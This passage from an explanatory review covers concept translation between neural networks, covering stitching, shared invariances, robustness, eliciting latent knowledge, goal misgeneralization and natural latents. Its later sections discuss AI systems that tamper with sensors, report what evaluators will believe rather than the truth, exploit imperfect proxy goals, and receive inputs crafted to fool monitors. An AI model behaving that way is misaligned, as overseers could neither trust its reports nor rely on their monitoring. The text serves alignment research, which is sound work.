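*A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) explains why ordinary inputs don't reveal these differences. One network might recognise cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two networks respond to the same photographs and look similar. Changing a picture of a toucan until the tail network's state matches its state for a cat produces a toucan with a cat's tail, and the ear network's ear detector doesn't respond to it. Ordinary stitching tests also miss the difference, because they run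 both networks on photographs in which ears and tails appear together.

### How much do two networks ignore in common?

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) introduced the term "identically represented inputs" in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* and used such inputs to compare networks. An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a network's state the same. To measure how far network B shares network A's invariances, they synthesised images that produce the same states in A as a set of originals. They then ran B on the original and synthesised images and compared the two resulting sets of states with the similarity index CKA, which is 1 for a perfect match.

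The tests used small image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Some classifiers had ordinary training and others had adversarial training, the most common form of robust training. Adversarial training teaches a network to classify images correctly even after small changes designed to cause errors. The table gives the results for the last layer before the classifier, with a range where results for the two directions differ.

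| Networks compared | CKA on ordinary images | Shared invariance | Shared invariance, worst case | Same answer on synthetic images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary | 0.97 | 0.56–0.61 | 0.06–0.09 | 35–52 |
| Two robust | 0.94 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.08–0.10 | 89–90 |
| Ordinary and robust, images made for the robust one | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.07 | 56 |
| Ordinary and robust, images made for the ordinary one | 0.54 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 14 |

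The two ordinary networks differed only in their random starting weights, and by CKA they were almost identical on ordinary images. On images synthesised for one of them, they gave the same answer about half the time or less. Ordinary networks also shared fewer invariances in later layers than in early ones. This is a problem for translation because stitching often looks most successful in the later layers.

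For the worst-case column, the search also pushed B's state as far as possible from its state for the original image. By this measure, even the two robust networks ignored almost none of the same differences. Nanda and colleagues consider the measure too pessimistic for comparing networks, and the search did not limit how strange the images could look. But the measure is relevant if an attacker can submit any input to a monitor.

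They also simulated updates by training a network on 5,000 images, then 10,000, and so on up to 45,000. Successive versions shared more invariances as the data grew, until the gains levelled off. A developer could run the same comparison before reusing a monitor on the next version of a model.

In vision science, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to people. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) use "model metamers" to mean different inputs that a network represents identically. They synthesised images and sounds that networks couldn't distinguish from natural ones, then asked people to identify them. The researchers accepted a metamer only if the network's state matched its state for the original far better than chance and the network classified both the same way.

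People usually recognised metamers made from early layers. Many metamers made from the last layers looked or sounded like noise, and people were close to guessing on last-layer metamers overall. This held for ten standard image networks and two speech networks, and self-supervised training gave similar results. Training on Stylized ImageNet, which makes networks rely less on texture, didn't help.

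Like people, other networks generally failed to recognise metamers from the late layers of a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. Across networks and layers, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly the ones that people recognised. Feather and colleagues conclude that many of a network's invariances are specific to that network and aren't needed for the task.

They also warn that passing the test means little by itself. A network that copied its input would pass, because it ignores nothing. In translation, a source network that ignores nothing isn't missing any information, but T can still pick the wrong feature from its states.

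### Invariance-aware stitching

Athanasiadis and colleagues build identically represented inputs into stitching itself. Their procedure has three steps:

1. For each fitting image x, synthesise an image x′ that gives the source nearly the same state, starting from noise and taking 200 steps.
2. Show x′ to both networks, and fit T so that the stitched network behaves as the receiver does on x′.
3. Run the stitched network on ordinary test images and measure how well it agrees with the receiver.

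The source's states are almost the same as in ordinary stitching, so only the receiver's side of the fitting data changes. If the receiver ignores the same differences as the source, it responds to x′ much as it does to x, and T is similar to the one ordinary stitching produces. Otherwise, T learns to reproduce the receiver's response to x′, which the receiver may process as noise, and the stitched network does badly on ordinary images.

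In the coloured digits example, suppose the source contains only colour. The source then can't tell a green 1 from a green image of any other shape. If the shapes are random, the receiver's readings average 0 for both colours, so the best T returns 0 for every image. D is then 1 on the original matched images, whereas ordinary fitting gives a D of 0 and hides the problem.

To compare outputs, they use an agreement score. If g and h are the lists of class probabilities from the receiver and the stitched network on the same image, the score is

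g·h / max( g·g, h·h ).

The similarity is 1 if the two lists of probabilities are identical. If the receiver gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the stitched network gives them 0.1 and 0.9, it is about 0.22. The average over images measures how closely the networks agree on individual images, which overall accuracy can't measure.

They stitched four sources into the same CIFAR-10 classifier, in order of increasing difference:

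- the receiver itself
- a network trained in the same way from different random weights
- a network that learned its features without labels, and then had a classifier fitted on top
- a network trained on images with an added coloured pixel pattern that gave away the class

The last network did barely better than guessing on unaltered photographs, so it had learned little besides the pixels. For this source, the researchers also added the pixels to the fitting and test images, so that each network could use the cue it had learned.

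Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four sources, including the pixel network, whether it was fitted to labels, the receiver's outputs or the receiver's internal states. With invariance-aware stitching, agreement fell more steeply the more the source differed from the receiver, and for the pixel network it quickly fell to chance. Smith and colleagues' colour and shape networks had shown the need for a test that gives this result.

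Poor synthetic images probably did not cause the fall. When the researchers ran a control that fitted T to the correct labels instead of the receiver's responses, the synthetic images worked about as well as ordinary ones. The source's states therefore still contained information about the class, and the fall came from the receiver's responses to the synthetic images. The main pattern also appeared with two other types of network and on larger photographs, although on those the synthetic images matched the originals less closely in the early or middle layers.

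The method can miss a translation that uses only colour when the source contains both shape and colour. Its synthetic images preserve the source's state, so an image made from a matched digit still has matching shape and colour. If the receiver reads the shape correctly, every translation with a + b = 1 fits as well as before, including the one that uses only colour. The cycle-error alarm fails instead when the source contains only colour, so using both methods would catch more than using either alone.

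### A cue that neither network had learned

A translation can also exploit a cue that neither network uses. To test this, Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched a source trained on ten ImageNet classes into the CIFAR-10 classifier. They fitted T on images with pixel patterns that gave away the class, though neither network had seen these patterns in training. In one version, the pattern had a fixed position for each class, which made it easier to use. In another, the position was not fixed. A third version replaced the patterns with random noise.

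They then measured agreement on test images with the right patterns and subtracted agreement on images with the patterns swapped between classes. A large difference means the stitched network relies on the pixels. Ordinary stitching relied on them under every objective, most when the place was fixed. Invariance-aware stitching greatly reduced the difference, often nearly to zero, except when the fit used correct labels.

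This result needs some caution, because a translation that learns nothing useful also has a difference of zero. If the synthetic images are only noise to the receiver, its responses have no connection with the original classes, so T can't learn to predict them from the pixels or from anything else. The researchers acknowledge that settings that avoid the cue best tend to give lower agreement overall.

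The choice of objective affects this balance. Athanasiadis and colleagues add one called functional latent alignment, which sits between direct matching and task loss matching. It compares the stitched network with the receiver at the stitch and at each later layer up to the last one before the classifier. If r_l(x) is the receiver's state at layer l and r̃_l(x) is the stitched network's, the objective is to minimise the average over layers and inputs of

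‖ r̃_l(x) − r_l(x) ‖ / ‖ r_l(x) ‖.

One training objective gives less weight to errors at the stitch that the receiver's later layers remove. In convolutional networks, this objective gave higher agreement than direct matching and avoided the pixel cue about as well. In a small transformer, direct matching avoided the cue best. Matching the receiver's outputs generally gave transformers the highest agreement but relied more on the cue. In a larger transformer, it also failed the simplest check, which was to recover the identity map when the network is stitched to itself.

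No objective was best in every case, and the researchers say there is no "oracle" for functional similarity to settle which result is right, so they judge the methods by whether the results match reasonable expectations, such as low agreement for the pixel network. Concept translation has a more definite target, since D measures agreement for that concept directly. Invariance-aware stitching measures agreement across all the classes, so it could miss a failure on a concept that the classes don't depend on.

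### Can a robust network replace an ordinary one?

Adversarial training chooses a network's weights to minimise the average of its worst loss on each image:

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ), y ).

Here δ is a change to the image and ε limits its size. Robust accuracy is the percentage of correct answers when an attacker can choose δ.

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, tested whether robustly trained networks are compatible with ordinary ones. When they fitted T for ordinary accuracy, stitching worked in both directions at every layer. However, the stitched network lost its robust accuracy if the source was an ordinary network and the stitch came after the first few layers. With a robust source, it kept robust accuracy only if the stitch was near the end.

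Stitching also damaged robustness when the source and receiver were the same robust network. At many layers, inserting one affine layer fitted for accuracy made the network more accurate but much less robust. The network is compatible with itself, so the translation must have caused the damage. It could have done so by amplifying cues that robust training had suppressed. For example, if training had shrunk a useful but fragile cue to a twentieth of its former size in the state, a map that multiplied that direction by 20 would restore the cue, along with its weakness to attack.

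The remedy is to include attacked images when fitting T. The researchers minimised a mixture of the ordinary loss and the worst-case loss,

(1 − α) L( g_R(T(f_S(x))), y ) + α max over δ of L( g_R(T(f_S(x + δ))), y ).

With α at 0.5 or 1, this preserved both kinds of accuracy when two robust networks were stitched together. When only one of the networks was robust, the stitched network generally wasn't. The main exception was when the source network was robust and the stitch was near the output. When matching was hard and α was 1, the stitched network often gave most images the same label, which guarantees that one answer in ten is right whatever the attacker does.

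Balogh and Jelasity think stitching works near the output because the networks cluster inputs by class there, and Smith and colleagues later explained their own stitches the same way. Balogh and Jelasity supported this explanation by connecting networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs to networks trained on pictures of house numbers, and found that the last layers were still interchangeable. Good accuracy at a late layer is therefore weak evidence that robust and ordinary networks represent the same concepts.

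Athanasiadis and colleagues repeated the comparison with two ordinary and two robust networks. They fitted and tested each stitch separately on clean and attacked images. Ordinary stitching on clean images again suggested all pairs were compatible. Invariance-aware stitching revealed clear differences between robust and ordinary networks, and the two robust networks agreed best with each other. This matches Nanda and colleagues' table, where the two robust networks shared far more invariances than any other pair.

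### Are all robust networks alike?

The idea that robust networks tend towards a universal set of representations comes from *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022), the paper Jones explains with the cat and toucan example. Across nine types of ImageNet classifier, the average CKA between pairs was 0.67 on ordinary photographs and much lower on photographs altered to keep only the features that one network used. Similarity on the altered photographs rose with robustness, even between very different architectures.

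Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, found the claim only partly right. On altered images, more robust networks agreed more in both their states and their answers. On ordinary images, their answers agreed less as robustness rose. Their states became more similar on the full ImageNet by four measures, but three of the four showed no significant trend on CIFAR-10 or a 100-class version of ImageNet.

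This seems to conflict with the high agreement between robust networks in invariance-aware stitching, but Klabunde and colleagues compared intact networks, each with its own classifier, whereas a stitched network uses the receiver's classifier. They traced much of the disagreement to the classifiers. When they replaced the robust networks' classifiers with new ones trained on the networks' states, the new classifiers agreed with each other more than the originals had, despite being less accurate and somewhat less robust.

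That's encouraging for translated concepts, because D applies one readout to both states and doesn't depend on two readouts learned separately. But by three of the four measures, the most robust networks' states were more similar on images where their answers differed than on images where they agreed. So a high average similarity between two robust networks can't replace measuring D.

The training method also matters. Nanda and colleagues compared three forms of robust training that gave similar accuracy and robustness, and found that the networks mostly shared invariances only moderately (around 0.5). Feather and colleagues found that adversarial training made metamers easier for people and other networks to recognise, though metamers from late layers were still harder to recognise than natural images. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the more robust ones didn't have significantly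 more recognisable metamers. Two other networks had different designs but the same robustness, and their metamers differed greatly in how recognisable they were. A tester therefore can't use a robustness score to predict whether two networks ignore the same things.

### Do the same small changes affect both networks?

An attack transfers if a change designed against one network also affects another. Attacks that move both readings equally leave D unchanged, so the attacks that endanger a translation are those that affect only one network.

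McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes*, fitted linear readouts to 14 ordinary image networks and several robust ones to predict how strongly brain regions for faces, bodies and scenes respond to a photograph. These readouts resemble concept readouts, and readouts on different networks had the same target. The networks predicted the brain responses about equally well.

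The researchers then changed each photograph slightly to shift a network's prediction as far as possible. Changes too faint for people to notice moved the ordinary networks' predictions far outside the normal range, while random noise of the same size barely moved them. So a readout fitted to a meaningful target is still vulnerable to such changes if the underlying network is. The robust networks' predictions were much more stable.

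Changes designed against one ordinary network had little effect on the others. The directions that two ordinary networks were most sensitive to had a cosine close to 0. The robust networks shared more directions, and changes designed against them transferred better. When made larger, these changes also became meaningful to people, for example by making part of a picture look more or less like a face.

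Robust training may not fully explain the better transfer, because the robust networks in this study all had the same architecture. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 image architectures and found that changing the architecture affected transfer more than changing the random starting weights or training settings. Comparing robust networks with different architectures would be a fairer test.

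Attacks on image classifiers are known for transferring, and the weak transfer between ordinary networks may be due to the kind of attack used. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to images, optimised to work on many photographs at once, fooled other classifiers nearly as often as the one they targeted. Changes to internal states hardly transferred, as we would expect between networks with different coordinates. Causing any mistake is also easier than causing a particular one, and Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon point out in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that attacks aimed at a chosen wrong class transfer less well. Moving a concept readout in a chosen direction is closer to causing a particular mistake. McNeal and Ratan Murty also used a single small step, which gives attacks little chance to find a weakness that networks share.

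Even a little robustness seems to help attacks transfer. *Uncovering Universal Features* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) suggests that the features of one slightly robust network may be informative about every ordinary network trained on the same data. If so, a tester could use such a network to find input changes that affect many networks. But to find a large D, the tester should still search on the actual source and receiver, because the most important changes affect the two differently.

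### What robust training does for a translation

We can estimate the benefit from the gradients used to search for a large D. Let a be the length of the gradient of the translated reading, b the length of the gradient of the receiver's own reading, and ρ the cosine between them. A small change to the input, of length ε, can alter the signed gap between the readings by at most about

ε √( a² + b² − 2abρ ).

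For two ordinary networks with a = b = 1 and ρ = 0, this limit is 1.41ε. If robust training reduces both gradient lengths to 0.1 and raises the cosine to 0.5, the limit falls to 0.1ε, about 14 times smaller. Nearly all of this reduction comes from the shorter gradients, since the limit would be 0.14ε even if the cosine stayed at 0.

The translation needs robust fitting too, because a depends on T as well as on the source. Balogh and Jelasity's self-stitching experiment shows that one carelessly fitted affine layer can remove a lot of protection. Making only one network robust leaves the other network's reading vulnerable. With a = 0.1, b = 1 and ρ = 0, the limit is about ε, only 30% lower than with two ordinary networks.

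Robust training also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In one of Nanda and colleagues' comparisons, that accuracy fell from 95.0% to 80.4%, and robust accuracy rose from 0% to only 51.5%. Training with one step instead of ten to find each attack gave 87.2% and 34.6%, respectively. A less accurate receiver is a worse standard for D, because D uses the receiver's readings as the correct answers.

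The protection applies mainly to changes like those used in training. In their experiments on small images, Athanasiadis and colleagues changed each pixel by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. That limit excludes swapping a red background for a green one, new camera angles, unfamiliar objects and rare combinations of familiar features. Some robust networks may handle these better, but the training doesn't ensure it. Feather and colleagues found no relation between how recognisable a network's metamers were and how well it performed on unusual images such as line drawings and silhouettes.

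A cue can be robust and still be wrong. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 8 levels can't disguise a solid red background, so the colour network already resists such attacks on its main cue. Adversarial training on matched digits doesn't push it to learn shape, and might make it rely on colour even more, because small changes can blur a digit's edges more easily than they can recolour the whole background. After such training, D on a red 1 would be as large as before.

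## Does a goal written in one network's concepts survive outside the fitting data?

A system that pursues a translated goal can produce red 1s, whereas a monitor misreads a red 1 only when one appears in its input. The question of how to keep a goal when the underlying model changes predates stitching, and an early method came from work on models small enough to write out by hand.

### A goal carried between two small models

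That method comes from *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), which uses "ontology" to mean an agent's model of its environment. Suppose an agent models the world with classical physics and aims to keep a region at a set temperature, which it calculates from the movement of atoms. If its designers give it a quantum model instead, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the goal may no longer refer to anything. Defining the goal in terms of sensor readings would avoid this, since the sensors stay the same. But de Blanc considers that unsatisfactory, because people care about the world and a reward signal is only a proxy for it.

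A function U scores the states of the old model. A map φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over old states, and the new goal, written U∘φ, is the expected old score under that distribution. Here φ is the translation, with the new model as the source and the old one as the receiver. A second map, ψ, goes the other way. Together the maps should let each model simulate the other, so that translating a state, taking an action in the other model and translating the result back gives nearly the same prediction as taking the action directly.

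Write P_x for a model's table of transition probabilities under action x, and A for its table of sensor readings in each state. The method chooses φ and ψ to minimise

Σₓ KL( P_x(new) ‖ ψ P_x(old) φ ) + KL( A(new) ‖ A(old) φ )

plus the same terms with the two models exchanged. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how badly the second set of probabilities predicts outcomes drawn from the first.

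In the one worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end, then learns that the corridor has five squares. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor to the corresponding end of the old one, and each end's neighbour to its counterpart. It split the new middle square about evenly between the two old interior squares. The translated goal gives 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to every other square, as we'd want.

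The example is easy because the agent's sensors identify both ends directly. If the goal had been the square next to the right-hand end, the same φ would assign a value of 1 to that square and 0.496 to the middle square. De Blanc also describes the round trip from the new model and back as close to the identity. This is true at the ends, but the middle square returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

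This method has no fitting data. It compares the models in every state and under every action, so rare states count as much as common ones. That is feasible with five squares, but de Blanc says it is infeasible for large models, and leaves open how to handle continuous models, new sensors and different time steps.

Another limitation, which more computing power wouldn't remove, is that the formula depends only on what the models predict. Suppose the old model has separate states for "real diamond" and "perfect fake", which produce the same sensor readings and respond to every action in the same way. Swapping the two in φ and ψ leaves every term unchanged, yet it makes the agent prefer the fake. This is the same kind of error as the earlier swap of "harmful" and "urgent", and even a comparison over all states wouldn't detect it.

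### Why pursuing a goal is harder on the map than measuring it

The earlier translation, (s + k)/2, fits matched digits perfectly by giving shape and colour equal weight. Here s and k instead stand for amounts of two goods that a planner can buy, each zero or more. The true goal is s. A unit of s costs 4, a unit of k costs 1, and the planner has a budget of 4.

Spending everything on s gives s = 1 and a translated score of 0.5. Spending everything on k gives k = 4 and a translated score of 2. The planner therefore buys only k, and the true score is 0. If the two goods came only in equal amounts, as in the fitting data, the planner could afford 0.8 of each, and both scores would be 0.8. The translation is exact for equal amounts, but a planner free to choose other amounts can raise the translated score from 0.8 to 2 by buying only k.

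A monitor using the same translation could do well. Suppose one available plan in 1,000 raises only k, and all the others have s = k. A monitor that reads plans at random misjudges one in 1,000 on average. A planner that draws 1,000 plans and takes the one with the highest score has a 63% chance of choosing a bad one, and with 10,000 plans the chance is above 99.99%. The translation's average error is the same in each case. The planner in effect runs half of the search for a large D, because it raises the translated reading without checking the receiver's own.

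The damage depends on what the planner can buy as well as on the translation. For a score as + bk with a + b = 1, the planner buys k only if b > a/4, which means b > 0.2. At b = 0.1, the translation is wrong on every mismatched outcome, but the planner still spends everything on s. To pursue the goal, the planner needs a translation that ranks the right option first, even if the other scores are inaccurate.

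A limit on k also helps. If nobody can buy more than 1 unit of k, the planner using (s + k)/2 buys that unit and spends the remaining 3 on s, so the true goal reaches 0.75. Without that limit, if the planner also had a unit of s to sell, it would get 4 back, buy 8 units of k, and score 3.5, while the true goal would fall to −1.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), is the best-known statement of this problem for learned models. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

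The report describes a hypothetical vault that protects a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and a planner picks a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these videos look good because the actions tamper with the camera. The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, since it forecasts the video correctly. So the designers attach a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to answer correctly.

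At least two reporters would pass this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor has inferred into human concepts. A human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers on every training example, so they have the same loss, but their answers differ when the video would fool a person. In the budget example, s is the diamond being safe and k is the diamond looking safe, and faking a video may well take less of the budget than stopping a thief. If the human labels contain mistakes, the human simulator fits them better because it reproduces the mistakes.

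Christiano and colleagues go through several penalties that might favour the direct translator, and find a counterexample to each:

- Penalising complexity fails if the predictor is very large, because translating from it gets more complicated while simulating a person doesn't.
- Penalising computation fails if the human's reasoning is cheap enough to imitate.
- Penalising reporters that use the last stages of the prediction fails against a careful thief, who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody could ever notice. The predictor can then establish that people will believe the diamond is safe before it establishes whether the theft happens.

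They drop a strategy as soon as one plausible case defeats it, so we can't infer from these counterexamples how often a trained reporter would go wrong. They also thought some of the ideas, such as checking for consistency across many inputs, might still work. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%.

An affine translation can still track what people will believe instead of what is true, even though it is far too simple to simulate a person's reasoning. A source network that has learned to predict people may already represent "people will believe the diamond is safe" as a number, and an affine map can read that number as easily as any other.

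### An impossibility result, and how far it applies

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove part of this argument formally. They model the environment as a causal diagram, a graph whose arrows show which variables influence which others. Let S be the set of conditions available in training and σ be one condition. An agent is robustly capable on S if it acts optimally in every condition in S.

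Take two goals, U and V, and write Π_U(σ) for the set of policies that are optimal for U in condition σ. Training is ambiguous between U and V if

Π_U(σ) = Π_V(σ) for every σ in S.

Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. V diverges substantially from U if, in some condition σ′, every policy optimal for V performs very badly as measured by U.

Lemma 1 applies to any training procedure that may output any agent that is robustly capable for U on S. If training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent V, the procedure may output an agent that pursues V outside S. The proof uses an agent that is optimal for V in all conditions. This agent is also optimal for U in training, so its behaviour there cannot rule it out, but it performs very badly by the standard of U in σ′.

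The two main theorems apply this to honesty. An answer counts as honest if the agent's own model gives it the highest probability. Let Y be the true answer, E the answer an evaluator believes, and o what the agent observes. Training rewards the agent when its answer equals E.

Theorem 5.1 concerns evaluators who make learnable mistakes in training, which means that for some condition in S and some question,

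argmax_y P(E = y | o) ≠ argmax_y P(Y = y | o).

Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest and reports what the evaluator will think. For example, if an engineer who labels code always overlooks the same kind of bug, an agent gets the most reward by approving code with that bug.

Theorem 5.2 assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but makes some in a condition outside S. A procedure that is indifferent between robustly capable agents may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest agent. Even if all the engineer's labels were correct, the agent could have learned to predict the engineer's judgments. The difference would show only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

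The word "may" is necessary because Theorem 5.2 gives no probability. The theorem also assumes indifference among solutions that fit equally well, whereas real training methods are more likely to produce some of these solutions than others. The theorem would not cover a method that happened to favour honesty, or one that gave feedback on the agent's internal states as well as its behaviour. Theorem 5.1 has its own technical restrictions, including that the agent's decision affects nothing in the environment except its reward.

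In their theorems, Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables, and they explicitly set aside the case where the agent's concepts don't match the developers'. Applying the theorems to translated goals is therefore an inference, and some parts carry over better than others.

Lemma 1 carries over well, because its proof needs only two goals that recommend the same actions in training. The budget example fits the lemma if s and k come only in equal amounts in training and are sold separately under σ′. The goals s and (s + k)/2 both recommend 0.8 of each in training, but under σ′ they lead to true scores of 1 and 0, respectively.

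Indifference carries over less well, because least squares with the smallest weights doesn't treat the translations that fit equally. In this example it always picks (s + k)/2, so the failure is certain, but with other features the same preference could pick the right translation. The honesty theorems are the hardest to apply, because they rely on a fact about which answer is most probable under the agent's model. If the source network has no variable that matches the receiver's concept, it's unclear what a correct translation would be. A translated readout is also one way to get feedback on internal states, but the translation must be checked before anyone can use that feedback to avoid the theorem's conclusion.

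### Agents that kept their skills and lost their goal

Experiments with game-playing agents have produced the kind of bad result that Lemma 1 shows is possible. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022), an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still avoided obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this failure.

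One of their mazes closely matches the coloured digits. The agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, following colour rather than shape.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) stress in *Goal Misgeneralization* that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when all the feedback is correct. One of their agents learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When paired with a partner that visited them in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe the negative rewards it received. Another agent fought monsters in 25-step episodes and learned to value shields too highly. In longer episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this because they included periods without monsters.

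In a third experiment, the agent itself caused the shift. It earned rewards by chopping trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. While it was unskilled, chopping faster was always better. Once it became good at chopping, it cleared the forest and earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. It could learn this because it kept receiving the true reward and the trees eventually grew back. When an empty forest could not regrow, the agent still drove the trees extinct and could not recover. An agent whose reward comes through a faulty translation would not receive the true reward, and the reward it did receive would stay high even after it cleared the forest.

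None of these agents used a translation, but they show that a system can learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training.

### Are some concepts bound to translate?

A more optimistic line of work looks for concepts that any good model of the world must contain in some form. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each explain observations X₁ and X₂ with hidden variables of their own, called latents. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

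- Mediation: once Λ is known, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Λ accounts for everything they share.
- Redundancy: either observation alone is enough to work out Λ.

Temperature is the standard example. Any sizeable chunk of a gas in equilibrium is enough to determine its temperature, and given that temperature, the details of distant chunks are independent of each other.

Their Theorem 2 assumes that Bob's latent also satisfies mediation and that Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to the observations. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he has, if and only if hers is natural. If X₁ and X₂ each determine Alice's latent, it contains only information they share, and Bob's latent contains all of that information because it satisfies mediation. Conversely, Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, so a latent that always translates must be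 computable from either one alone.

The result still holds approximately when the two conditions have small errors. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, and then another 1,000. The two batches nearly always agree on whether heads or tails is more common. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's majority, so by the theorem, knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

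This answers de Blanc's first example well. If the classical and quantum models make the same predictions about a gas, and both explain what its parts have in common, a goal about temperature can carry over even though the new model no longer contains the atoms. But a given pair of observations may have no natural latent. For example, a goal about whether one hidden diamond is real may fail the redundancy condition, because most observations may carry no information about that diamond.

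The assumption that both models already agree in their predictions is a bigger problem. Suppose the left and right halves of every matched digit each show its shape and colour, and otherwise vary independently. Alice's latent is the shape and Bob's is the colour. Both latents satisfy the conditions and Alice and Bob predict the same pictures, so the theorem correctly concludes that Alice's latent is a function of Bob's, namely "green means 1". A red 1 has probability zero for both agents, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

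If both agents also expected mismatched digits, colour alone would no longer account for what the two halves share. Bob's latent would have to include the shape, and the theorem would then guarantee that shape can be recovered from it. The guarantee therefore covers only the inputs on which the two models agree. It also establishes only that some function exists, which may not be affine and which a fit may not find.

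*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* gives a discouraging example of what can happen when two agents' predictions agree only approximately. A channel takes in a million bits. One agent is almost certain that the channel copies them, and the other is almost certain that it outputs unrelated noise, but each gives the other's view a probability of about 2⁻⁵⁰. The KL divergence between their predictions is therefore only about 50 bits, which is small for a system of this size. Yet the first agent has an approximately natural latent containing all million bits, and the second has one that contains nothing.

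One can object, much as commenters on the post did, that these agents hold very different views and that the KL divergence is a poor measure of closeness here. The post describes another way to construct the latents, by resampling each observation given the others. With latents constructed this way, the agents in this example would differ by only about 100 bits in what each value of the latent implies about the observations. A bound of this sort holds in general, but it gets weaker as the number of observed variables grows.

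According to *A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural*, when data come from several sources, a latent that stays approximately natural as the mixing weights change is approximately natural for each source separately. A developer could therefore check a concept across photographs, drawings and diagrams by varying their proportions. This check would not show whether the concept is natural for a source left out of the mixture.

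Developers usually replace a network because the new one predicts better, so a goal carried from the old network to the new one moves between networks that disagree somewhere. Wentworth and Lorell require the networks to agree only on the observations in question, so their result covers goals about things the old network already predicted well. But a planner with a better model may find its best options where the old network's predictions were wrong, and the result doesn't cover those cases.

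### Keeping more than one candidate

A system doesn't have to commit to one goal when the fitting data are consistent with several. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried this on the game with the coin. Their agent trained on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then explored 50 levels without rewards, with the coin in random places. A proprietary algorithm compared the new images with the old ones and produced two candidate rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end.

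A standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 new levels, barely more than the 55.50% for a policy that moved right at random. An agent that maximised the average of the two candidates got it in 65.42%. When a person looked at one picture for each candidate and chose the correct one, the figure rose to 71.70%.

Armstrong and colleagues say this solves the CoinRun problem. That seems too strong, because the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels. They don't report a score for an agent trained on the true reward with randomly placed coins, so we can't tell how many of the misses came from lack of skill. But the single choice between two pictures clearly helped. The same approach would suit translations, since a person could decide which of two candidate translations is right on the inputs where they disagree.

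Averaging the candidates is risky, though, because the average of s and k is (s + k)/2, the goal that failed in the budget example. Averaging probably worked in CoinRun because each candidate reward was worth at most 1 and an agent could often earn both. A more cautious planner would maximise the lower of the two candidate scores. The results below use the same prices and budget.

| What the planner maximises | s bought | k bought | True goal |
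|---|---|---|---|
| s | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| (s + k)/2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| (s + k)/2, with k limited to 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 |
| The lower of s and k | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The cautious planner does nearly as well as one that knows the true goal by returning to outcomes where s = k, as in the fitting data. If it guarded against every score as + bk with a + b = 1, it could choose only such outcomes, because any outcome where s and k differ is rated arbitrarily low by some of those scores. Guarding against fewer candidate scores gives the planner more freedom, but protects it only if the true goal is among them or never falls below the lowest of them.

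### Asking when the candidates disagree

A system could stop and ask when the candidates disagree about an outcome, instead of avoiding every such outcome. On the plan with k = 4, the candidates s and k give scores of 0 and 4, so a modest threshold on the difference would trigger a question. On any plan with s = k they agree, and the system can go ahead. The answer to a question also supplies information that the fitting data lacked. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a forum discussion, asks where that information could come from if a system did extend human concepts correctly from a small, narrow dataset. One reply is that it comes from assuming that a true boundary exists and extending the concept conservatively, in small steps.

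Settling every direction could take many questions, because a small fitting set can leave thousands of directions unconstrained and each numerical answer settles at most one. A planner would need answers only about the directions that its best plans exploit, which may be far fewer. A mistake shared by all the candidate translations would never prompt a question.

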